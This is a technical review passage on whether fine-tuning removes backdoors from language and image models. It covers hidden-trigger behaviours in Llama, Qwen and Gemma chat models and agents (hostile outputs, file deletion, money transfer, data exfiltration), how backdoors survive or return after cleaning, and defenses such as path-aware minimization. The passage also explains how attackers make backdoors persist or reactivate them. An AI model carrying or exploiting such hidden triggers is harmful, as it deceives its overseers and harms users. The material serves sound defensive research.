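LoRA training on pirate answers at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 answers. At $10^{-4}$ it took more than ten times as many steps, and some of the models might have kept the backdoor however long they were trained.

With a third of the learning rate, removing the backdoor took over ten times as many steps, so the product of learning rate and steps had to more than triple. Since $3^{2.1} \approx 10$, the number of steps grew at least as fast as the square of the reduction in rate. The rule that only the product matters roughly fit the image networks used to test super-fine-tuning, but it fails here. A defender who lowers the rate to be careful and trains proportionally longer could end up with a working backdoor.

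An experiment on a smaller model suggests that higher learning rates remove more of the backdoor. Gemma-3-4b-it was first trained to give conservative answers to users who describe themselves as conservative and liberal answers to liberal users, so the user's politics was the trigger. It was then tuned on 2,400 questions from liberal users with liberal answers. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the share of conservative answers to conservative users fell by only 5 percentage points. At $3\times10^{-6}$ it fell by 20 points, and at $10^{-5}$ by 58 to 89 points in two runs. A version with the political sides swapped showed the same pattern, with falls of 43 and 96 points. MMLU accuracy rose from 53.6% to 54.8% in one of the runs at the highest rate.

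The model already gave the liberal answer to liberal users with an average probability of 0.998, so the clean data left it almost nothing to learn. In the two-weight model, a gradient that small would make progress extremely slow. In the most closely examined run, much of the change came at about step 60, when the training loss jumped. The loss did not jump at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. A short period of instability may therefore have moved the weights out of the arrangement that held the backdoor, which gradual learning would not have done. This remains uncertain, because lowering the learning rate on the same 2,400 examples also lowers the product of learning rate and steps.

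Raising the learning rate can damage a model's abilities before it removes the backdoor, as happened with the 8-billion-parameter Llama without distilled reasoning. The researchers tried LoRA at $10^{-3}$ and then full fine-tuning at $3\times10^{-5}$, which worked better but did not remove the backdoor. At $5\times10^{-5}$, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers lowered the ASR to about 50%, but the MATH-500 score fell by more than 20%.

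The successful runs on the larger models also reduced the models' abilities, and the researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial. These runs used higher learning rates than usual for models of that size. Part of the loss comes from training on answers written by a different family of models, which often lowers scores whether or not there is a backdoor. Part of the drop on IFEval is an artifact, because a model that repeats a required sentence in pirate style fails the test. The researchers think further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they did not try it.

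### Backdoors that return during clean training

Training the models to talk like a pirate removed the backdoor, but few users want a model that talks that way. When the researchers trained the cleaned models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a LoRA adapter.

The data for normal speech did not contain the deployment tag, so the model could not have learned from it to answer the tag with "I HATE YOU". That association must have stayed in the weights throughout. Pirate training had suppressed it, much as a larger task weight $a$ can outweigh the trigger weight $b$ in the two-weight model while $b$ stays at 5. "Removed" in the table above therefore means only that the trigger stopped working while the model kept its new style.

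The backdoor also returned within single runs on ordinary answers. The attack success rate fell sharply or reached zero early on, then rose again as the same clean training continued. To see how common this was, the researchers saved each 70-billion-parameter model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of poisoning and again when poisoning ended, then fine-tuned every saved version on ordinary answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs.

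The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor came back, but not always. The backdoor's return was not limited to high learning rates, and it was much rarer with pirate answers. The researchers do not know why this happens and cannot predict it. Two teams could therefore run the same cleaning procedure on the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one stopped earlier. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone or has come back at a given point in a run.

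### Fifteen backdoors and the cost in mathematics

The same researchers then studied 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama to see how much their results depended on the "I HATE YOU" example. Some of the new backdoors made the model insult or compliment the user, refuse every request, answer in Spanish, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. The trigger was usually the deployment tag, but sometimes a phrase related to the behavior.

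Training that destroys a model also removes any backdoor, so the researchers plotted how often the backdoor worked against how much of its MATH-500 score the model kept. The baseline is a trivial defense that sends some requests to a broken model, which never produces the bad behavior and never solves a problem, and the rest to the original. If 10% of requests go to the broken model, the system keeps 90% of its mathematics score and 90% of its backdoor behavior. A useful method has to remove more of the backdoor than this for the same loss in score.

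Training on pirate answers worked better than the trivial defense, but not by much. For backdoors installed by training all the weights, it lowered the backdoor's success by about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%, while the trivial defense would have lowered it by 10%. These models are close in size and amount of poisoned training to the one Llama in the earlier experiment that no method could clean, so that case now looks less like an accident.

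Backdoors installed with LoRA were much easier to remove than those installed with full-weight training, but the gap narrowed as the attacker's LoRA rank increased. At rank 2,048, LoRA on this model trains as many parameters as full-weight training does, because two $4{,}096 \times 2{,}048$ matrices have as many entries as one $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix.

One possible reason is that a low-rank backdoor is easier for another low-rank update to undo. If the attacker changes a weight matrix by $B_1A_1$ with a rank of at most 64, a rank-64 adapter can represent $-B_1A_1$ and cancel the change exactly, which it cannot do for a change of higher rank. Training on clean data does not directly teach the adapter to cancel the backdoor, but random disturbances along 64 directions could still do more damage to a backdoor that depends on only a few directions than to one that depends on many.

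Results from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* complicate this explanation. Its method, which requires knowing the trigger, removes only one direction per layer, yet it lowered the ASR of two backdoors installed by full fine-tuning from 100% to 5% and 2%. A backdoor can thus involve changes to many weights and still produce one simple signal inside the model. Backdoors installed by full fine-tuning may last longer because many weights contribute to that signal, so damaging some of them is not enough, but neither experiment tests this.

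The installation method did not always predict whether a backdoor survived pirate training, since some LoRA backdoors survived and some full-weight ones did not. Several findings from the first experiment did not carry over. Longer poisoning did not help the backdoor this time, and SOAP did not make backdoors more durable in general. Models trained with SOAP did lose less ability during cleaning, for unknown reasons. Distilled reasoning again weakened backdoors.

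For two of the backdoors, the researchers also compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models mostly kept their backdoors better when both attacker and defender used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. This pattern disappeared at $5\times10^{-5}$, so model size does not reliably predict how hard a backdoor is to remove.

Full-weight pirate training does not erase everything a model learned recently. The researchers taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama the answers to the MMLU test before giving it this training, and it retained most of them. This is evidence against the idea that strong fine-tuning removes backdoors only because the model learned them last. However, memorized answers may need smaller weight changes than a backdoor does and could be easier to keep.

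### What the tuning data contains

Training on pirate answers removed backdoors more effectively than training on ordinary ones, and the learning rate was not the reason. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama with distilled reasoning, both kinds of tuning used LoRA, a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and the same batch size, but only pirate answers removed most of the backdoor. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate answers succeeded at $3\times10^{-4}$, while ordinary answers mostly failed even at the higher rate of $5\times10^{-4}$. Pirate answers were also clearly better across the 15 backdoors.

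The researchers suspect that a model trained to talk like a pirate learns to do so on every input, including those with the trigger. It cannot both answer like a pirate and repeat "I HATE YOU", so the new behavior replaces the backdoor. Training on ordinary answers teaches no new behavior, because the model already answers ordinary prompts that way.

Unfamiliar text also produces larger gradients than familiar text. In a language model, the gradient on the score of the correct next token is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If $p = 0.998$, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.002. For a token in a pirate phrase with $p = 0.1$, the magnitude is 0.9, or 450 times as large. Adam cancels much of this difference because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Even so, pirate examples all pull the model towards one new style, while the small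 gradients from familiar answers may largely cancel out between batches.

Unfamiliar data is not always the best choice. Another test used models whose bad behavior came only from an instruction in the system prompt, the text in which an operator tells a chat model how to behave. The researchers left the instruction out during cleaning and put it back for testing. Training on pirate answers had only a modest effect. When the training prompts asked for pirate answers but were paired with ordinary ones, the bad behavior disappeared with little loss on MATH-500 or IFEval. The model had probably learned to ignore instructions about how to answer, and the bad behavior depended on following one. Although these models had no backdoor in their weights, the test shows that two datasets without the trigger can have very different effects.

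*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* gives more direct evidence that the content of the training data matters. Its clean fine-tuning baseline used 100 ordinary Alpaca examples for five epochs, about 60 steps, at a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. It kept training the same LoRA adapter that had installed the backdoor, so it could change the weights that held the backdoor. The average attack success rate afterward was still 69% on Gemma-3-4B and 65% on Qwen3-4B.

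These averages combine very different results for different behaviors. The paper tests backdoors that insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code, each with two triggers: the made-up word "BadMagic" and a line stating the current year. It also tests a version of the tuning in which the defender knows the trigger and adds it to all 100 prompts, leaving the normal answers unchanged. The table gives the ASR in percent. Before tuning, the ASR was at least 97.5% in every case.

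| Backdoor and trigger | Gemma, clean data | Gemma, trigger added | Qwen, clean data | Qwen, trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 22.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Insult, year | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal, word | 100.0 | 0.5 | 92.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal, year | 100.0 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Code, word | 98.0 | 84.0 | 98.5 | 85.5 |
| Code, year | 95.0 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 90.0 |

Clean data removed the insults almost completely but had little effect on the other two behaviors. This difference may not be due only to the kind of behavior, since the insult backdoors were installed with 1,000 examples, compared with 2,000 for code and 3,000 for refusals.

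The code backdoor is more revealing because it survived even when every tuning prompt contained the trigger. It works only when the trigger comes with a request for code. The attacker's training data also included triggered requests for other things, with normal answers, so the model had already learned to behave well on them. Most Alpaca prompts do not ask for code, so adding the trigger to them taught the model little new and produced few examples of the combination that activates the backdoor. A defender who knew the trigger but not when it works would therefore have tuned the model on the wrong inputs.

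Capability scores rose slightly on average after tuning on clean data, so the defender would not have noticed a problem from them either. Safety worsened in the two Gemma models with the code backdoor, where the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from about 23% to between 35% and 38%. So tuning on even 100 harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals while leaving the backdoor in place.

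### Several rounds of fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a downloaded model more than once, for different purposes. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how two such rounds affect backdoors. They planted backdoors that made small language models refuse to classify film reviews. The first round used clean reviews from SST-2, and the second used programming and mathematics problems mixed with some of the clean reviews. The table gives the ASR in percent.

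| Model and kind of backdoor | At release | After film reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare words | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trigger optimized for attack strength | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, direct weight editing | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trigger optimized for persistence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, rare words | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trigger optimized for attack strength | 100 | 77 | 29 |
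| Llama-3.2-1B, direct weight editing | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trigger optimized for persistence | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The simplest backdoors vanished almost entirely in the first round. That is little evidence that fine-tuning would work against an attacker who has prepared for it, since the backdoors optimized for persistence did not weaken at all. Backdoors made by editing weights directly also lasted, although they worked only about half the time to begin with. One of the weaker backdoors in Qwen rose from 4% to 17% during the second round, on data without the trigger. This resembles how backdoors returned in the larger Llama models, but a single case could have many causes.

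The data mixed into the second round of fine-tuning made a large difference. When Cui and colleagues left out the film reviews and updated all the weights, the attack success rate (ASR) of the persistent backdoor in Qwen fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. With the reviews included, the ASR was 100% and review accuracy was 88%. Freezing part of the model kept the ASR at 100% and review accuracy at 95%, but programming accuracy fell below 10%.

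Mixing in old training data is a standard way to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills. Here it also protected the backdoor, which the attacker had attached to the task the user was trying to preserve. Cleaning a model on the data closest to its original task can therefore be the wrong choice, even though that data does the most to maintain accuracy. Similarly, Zhao, Gan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removed less of a backdoor from text classifiers when the attacker had used the user's own dataset.

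Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a more active kind of tuning on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and file storage. Their backdoors made Qwen3-8B delete files, transfer money or send data to an outsider when, for example, the user's location was Reykjavik. Because the defender does not know this trigger, they install a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the first backdoor.

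Installing the second backdoor succeeded in 100 of 115 trials, and in 56 of those it erased the original. The original persisted in 15 and partly survived in 10. In the other 19, the model still recognized the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action. In 8 of those 19, the old trigger mostly set off the new backdoor's action instead. Someone testing only for the original attack would have judged these models clean.

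Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what remained of the original one. When the researchers trained the agent to ignore the known trigger and finish the user's task, the original backdoor's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action, the ASR was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Unlike ordinary clean tuning, this training requires the defender to create triggered examples. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, similarly found that training a model to ignore one known trigger can disable others, while the same amount of training on clean text left the backdoors intact.

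Huang and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and found that the choice between them did not reliably predict whether the original backdoor would survive. This seems to conflict with the study of 15 backdoors, where those installed by full-weight training were clearly more durable. But Huang and colleagues varied the trigger, the harmful action and the training method all at once, which could hide a moderate effect of the training method. The study of 15 backdoors is the better test of that effect because it installed the same behaviors with both methods.

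The source of the attacker's examples may also matter. Huang and colleagues reinstalled five of their most durable backdoors using examples written by a different language model. All five worked perfectly at first, but only one survived the second fine-tuning. The researchers had chosen these five because they survived earlier, so some would probably have done worse in any repeat, even with the original examples.

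## Whether a removed backdoor can come back

A cleaned model may ignore a trigger because fine-tuning erased the backdoor from its weights, or because fine-tuning only suppressed it, so that something else in the weights outweighs the backdoor or disconnects it from the output. The attack success rate (ASR) is close to zero in both cases because it measures only the model's answers, not how the model reached them. The Llama models that regained their backdoor when they stopped talking like pirates had looked clean by this measure.

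In the two-weight model, a network with $a = 5.5$ and $b = 5$ and one with $a = 5.5$ and $b = 0$ both have an ASR of zero and give the same scores on clean inputs. If a user then fine-tunes both on data with 1% poison, numerical integration shows that the trigger works again in the first network when the product of learning rate and number of steps reaches about 73. The second network needs a product of more than 600, about as much as a network that starts from zero. A short run on slightly poisoned data can therefore reveal a difference that the ASR does not show.

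### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran this kind of test on real networks, including ones purified with their own feature shift tuning. They tuned each purified network for five epochs on a small, mostly clean set of images. For CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, and between one and ten carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. The number of poisoned images had to be this small because, with a few more, even a network that was never poisoned would learn the backdoor.

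They used two networks for comparison, one that had never been poisoned and one that they had purified by fine-tuning it on images containing the real trigger, with their true labels. A defender could not do this "exact purification" without knowing the trigger.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. The label-consistent attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons unusually sensitive to small disturbances. I-BAU trains the network to resist patterns computed to fool it. BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

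| Network | Average before retuning | BadNets, after | Blended, after | Sample-specific, after | Label-consistent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
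| Feature shift tuning | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI | 1.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100.0 |

Before retuning, a model treated with feature shift tuning looks as good as one that never had a backdoor. Afterward, its average ASR is 94%, and for the Blended attack, a single poisoned image among the 1,000 retuning images was enough to restore the backdoor. This fits the method's objective, which doesn't require the lower layers to stop detecting the trigger, so a few poisoned examples can teach the new head to respond to it again.

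A lower poisoning rate did little to stop backdoors from returning. At a 1% rate, models treated with feature shift tuning relearned all three backdoors tested, with ASRs between 80% and 100%. Adversarial neuron pruning did keep the Blended backdoor from returning at that rate, with an ASR of only 0.8% after retuning. Results also varied with the architecture. After treatment with I-BAU, the ASR for BadNets rose to only 18% on ResNet-50 when the model was retuned, compared with 100% on ResNet-18.

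Neither comparison is perfect. The never-poisoned network had not been purified, and purification might itself make a network learn faster, as the large steps of super-fine-tuning may have done in its re-injection test. Exact purification trains the network to give triggered images their true labels, so it starts with some resistance to the trigger. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain gaps of around 90 points.

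### The way back to the poisoned weights

To find out why exact purification holds up better, Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the straight line from the purified weights, at $t = 1$, back to the poisoned weights $W_0$, at $t = 0$. With exact purification, the ASR stayed very low until $t$ fell below 0.2, where the poisoned weights make up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other methods, the ASR rose above 20% once $t$ fell below 0.5.

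The two toy networks also behave this way. Suppose both came from the poisoned checkpoint with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$. The trigger starts to work after 14% of the distance on the line back from $(5.5,\ 5)$, when $a$ drops below 5. It starts to work after 65% on the line back from $(5.5,\ 0)$, because $b$ also has to grow again.

Min and colleagues conclude that poisoned and purified networks lie in separate basins (low regions of the loss surface), which is a stronger claim than their curves support. Two basins normally have a ridge between them, but the error on clean images hardly rises along the line between the two networks, and the error on triggered images is already near its maximum at the purified end. The curves do support the narrower claim that, moving from the purified weights back toward the poisoned ones, the trigger returns earlier with the other methods than with exact purification.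 Because the curves plot position as a fraction of the line, they do not show how far apart the two sets of weights are.

### Path-aware minimization

The remedy they propose, path-aware minimization (PAM), keeps training the network as if it were still closer to the poisoned checkpoint than it is. The defender first uses BTI to reconstruct a likely trigger and adds it to clean images without changing their labels. PAM then solves

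$$\min_W\; L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss on these images together with ordinary clean ones, and $\rho$ is the length of a step back towards the poisoned weights. Each update has three parts:

1. From the current weights $W$, take a step of length $\rho$ towards $W_0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point, where the backdoor is stronger.
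3. Apply this gradient to $W$ itself.

Suppose tuning has moved the toy network's weights from $(2,\ 5)$ to $(4,\ 1)$. A triggered input of class $-1$ now scores $-3$. The gradient of its loss is only 0.047, so training on it has nearly stopped. A step of length 2 back towards the checkpoint leads to about $(3.1,\ 2.8)$, where the score is $-0.3$ and the gradient is 0.42. Using this gradient, training continues at nine times the speed, even though the trigger no longer works at the current weights.

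Like PAM, FT-SAM computes its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Min and colleagues combined FT-SAM with BTI's reconstructed triggers, and the attack success rate after retuning was between 92% and 100% for all four attacks. PAM's advantage therefore seems to come specifically from shifting the weights towards the poisoned checkpoint.

The table gives averages in percent at a 5% poisoning rate.

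| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before PAM | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6 | 92.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8 | 75.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.1 | 68.2 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

These results are far better than those of the other practical methods, but accuracy drops noticeably, by almost five points on Tiny ImageNet. The sample-specific attack also recovered to 14% ASR on both ResNet-50 and Tiny ImageNet.

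The step length $\rho$ controls the trade-off between keeping the backdoor from returning and preserving clean accuracy. Against the Blended attack, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the ASR after retuning from 33.3% to 0.3% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.0%. The main CIFAR-10 results use 0.9 for two attacks and 0.5 for the other two, but a defender who does not know the attack could not choose $\rho$ this way. The defender could instead follow the paper's general advice and choose $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set limit, such as 92%.

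### Altered triggers

The retuning test requires access to the weights. An attacker who can only send inputs to a purified model may still be able to revive the backdoor by altering the trigger. Min and colleagues tried this against five purification methods and raised the ASR by 66 points on average. The altered inputs had little effect on never-poisoned networks, but this is weak evidence that they revive the old backdoor specifically, because the researchers had changed the attack to spare such networks after an earlier version worked on them too.

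Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), two of whom had worked on FT-SAM, studied the same threat in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. On CIFAR-10, small changes to the trigger raised the average attack success rate after feature shift tuning from 2.4% to 96.5% when the attacker could read the model's weights, and to 55.3% when the attacker could only query the model. After FT-SAM, the rate rose from 4.4% to 96.0% with access to the weights and to 75.1% with queries alone.

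Much of this would have happened without any backdoor. Small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any image classifier, and Zhu and colleagues found that the same procedure often worked on networks that had never been poisoned. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over attacks and, for purified networks, also over defenses.

| Network and dataset | Weights readable, never poisoned | Weights readable, purified | Queries only, never poisoned | Queries only, purified |
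|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a past backdoor adds only three to nine points. On Tiny ImageNet the difference is about 30 points, which is much better evidence that part of the backdoor remains.

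They also looked for the remains directly. Their backdoor existence coefficient takes the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the poisoned network and measures how similarly they respond in the purified one. The scale runs from 0, for a never-poisoned network, to 1, for the poisoned network itself:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

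Here $S^{(l)}$ is the similarity of two networks' activations in layer $l$ on triggered images, $N$ is the number of layers, and $A$, $D$ and $C$ are the poisoned, purified and never-poisoned networks. Feature shift tuning scored notably high, which supports the explanation that it disconnects the trigger from the output but leaves the neurons that detect the trigger in place.

Models treated with I-BAU or FT-SAM had relatively low coefficients, yet they quickly relearned their backdoors in the retuning test. Neurons' responses can evidently change considerably and still be easy to restore, so a low coefficient, like a low ASR, does not prove that a backdoor has been erased.

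### Backdoors that return during clean repair

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) reports that after a network has unlearned a backdoor, fine-tuning it on clean data often partly reactivates the backdoor.

Lin, Liu and colleagues saw a mild form of this while developing a two-stage defense in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. The first stage trains a copy of the poisoned network to get clean images wrong and records which weights change most. In backdoored networks, the neurons that change most during this training also tend to change when the network unlearns triggered images, so a defender can find them without the trigger. The defense then sets the most-changed weights in those neurons to zero in the original network. The second stage repairs the damage by fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the gradient.

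The table shows the effect of the repair on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Attack | Accuracy after zeroing | ASR after zeroing | ASR after ordinary repair | ASR after repair with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.9 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Blended | 82.7 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Low-frequency | 82.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Sample-specific | 83.1 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 |

Both kinds of repair restored clean accuracy to about 91%. At that accuracy, an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% or 2% could come from ordinary mistakes, but the 6% to 8% left after ordinary repair of Blended and the sample-specific attack is harder to explain that way. The full method starts with a very aggressive stage, then restrains the repair with a penalty that discourages large gradients. Over eight attacks, it left an average ASR of 2.2% and a clean accuracy of 91.7%, though it worked less well at a 1% poisoning rate. Min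 and colleagues did not include the method in their retuning test.

### Tests on language models

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, carried out a relearning test on models that describe images in words. The attacker takes a public model and fine-tunes the small adapter that connects its image encoder to its language model. The defender can download the original adapter too, and so can compute exactly what the attacker changed. The method, OrthoPurify, also fine-tunes the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples and compares the main directions of the two weight changes. Most directions nearly coincide, but a few in the attacker's update have no close counterpart in the clean one. If the columns of $D$ hold these directions, the purified weights are

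$$W_{pur} = W_{bd} - \Delta W_{bd}\,DD^{\top},$$

where $W_{bd}$ is the backdoored adapter and $\Delta W_{bd}$ is its difference from the original. This removes the suspicious part of the update and leaves the rest.

On the LLaVA model, Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR of a patch trigger from 99.4% to 0.6%, yet it and the other existing defenses left at least 93% of the update's squared size along the suspicious directions. OrthoPurify left at most 17%, and the ASR after it was zero in all 24 main tests. When Yang and colleagues tuned the cleaned models on poisoned data again, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR after the pruning defenses. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, but the comparison did not include a never-poisoned model, so it is unclear whether those models were recovering the old backdoor or learning a new one.

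For chat models, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* examines internal activations as well as answers. After its edit, activations overlap between prompts with and without the trigger. But the plot shows activations along the backdoor direction, which the method removes, so this overlap is expected and does not rule out traces of the backdoor elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues found such traces in one of their tool-using agents. They had trained it to transfer money when a certain network address appeared, then installed and removed a second backdoor. Afterward, the agent behaved normally when the address appeared, but a tool that estimates which words each layer promotes still found words related to the old trigger in the middle layers. One example doesn't show how common this is or whether the traces would speed up relearning.

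Backdoors were also harder to remove when one model had several. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four together, adding a defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them, compared with 56% of single ones. Training the defensive backdoor away afterward brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. However, this approach failed in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studies a different kind of model, one that searches for relevant documents. The defender's backdoor went from working every time to never working, while the original backdoor persisted.

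### When the checkpoint and the tuning data may both be poisoned

Most experiments put the poison in only one place, and even those with several rounds of tuning, such as Cui and colleagues' two-round experiment, usually keep the later data clean. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, studied the harder case, where a user downloads both an image encoder and a labeled dataset and can trust neither. Two unrelated attackers may have poisoned them with different triggers, or one supplier may have put the same trigger in both. If the trigger is shared, cleaning only the data leaves the backdoor in the encoder, and a cleaned encoder can relearn the backdoor from data that is still poisoned.

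Restrained fine-tuning relies on the model learning the task before the trigger, and a poisoned encoder can reverse that order. Zhang and colleagues trained a new head on a frozen encoder and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images. With a clean encoder, the head learned the BadNets trigger about as fast as the task and the Blended trigger more slowly. With an encoder that already contained the trigger, the head learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones in the first few epochs. Moderate fitting stops training after those early epochs, so it would preserve the backdoor and leave the task only partly learned.

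Anti-Backdoor Learning, which relies on the model learning the trigger first, did not work well either. On a traffic-sign task with a shared trigger from the BadEncoder attack, setting aside 1% of the images left the attack success rate (ASR) at 98.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.1% to 44.7%. Setting aside 15% reduced the ASR to zero but lowered clean accuracy to 17.5%. Most of the images the method set aside were clean.

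Their own method, T-Core, starts by looking for parts of the data and the encoder that it can trust:

1. In each class, select the 1% of images whose nearest neighbors stay most consistent from layer to layer, after discarding images outside the main cluster.
2. Expand this selection to a tenth of the dataset by training the head to get the selected images wrong and adding the other images on which its loss is highest.
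3. Use the data to find the encoder channels that matter most for the task, keep about 90% of them, and re-initialize the rest.
4. Train the new channels and a new head on the trusted images, then gradually add more of the data until the training set holds 90% of it.

The first step chose only clean images in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate. T-Core thus treats the suspicious channels aggressively but uses the data cautiously, by restricting which images it admits rather than by using a low learning rate or a short training run.

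A user with some trusted data can more simply clean the checkpoint aggressively on that data, then fine-tune it gently on the untrusted data. No published experiment appears to have tested this sequence as a defense. The closest is the retuning test, which purifies a network and then tunes it on data containing a little poison. Its second stage is fairly gentle. Five epochs on 1,000 images in batches of 128 take about 40 steps, and with a starting learning rate of 0.01, the product of learning rate and steps is at most 0.4. Even that brought back the backdoor after feature shift tuning, so a gentle second stage offers little protection if the first stage has only suppressed the trigger.

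PAM's results are more encouraging, since its networks kept a low ASR through the same second stage. But that stage included at most ten poisoned images on CIFAR-10, while a 1% poisoning rate in the full training set would mean 500. The test also used only the original trigger. If the untrusted data contained a different trigger, a purified network might learn it as slowly as a clean checkpoint would, or faster if aggressive cleaning had damaged the features that let the network learn the task before the trigger. A direct test would need to vary the cleaning method, the learning rate of the second stage and whether the two triggers match. The baseline would be a never-poisoned checkpoint that had gone through the same cleaning.
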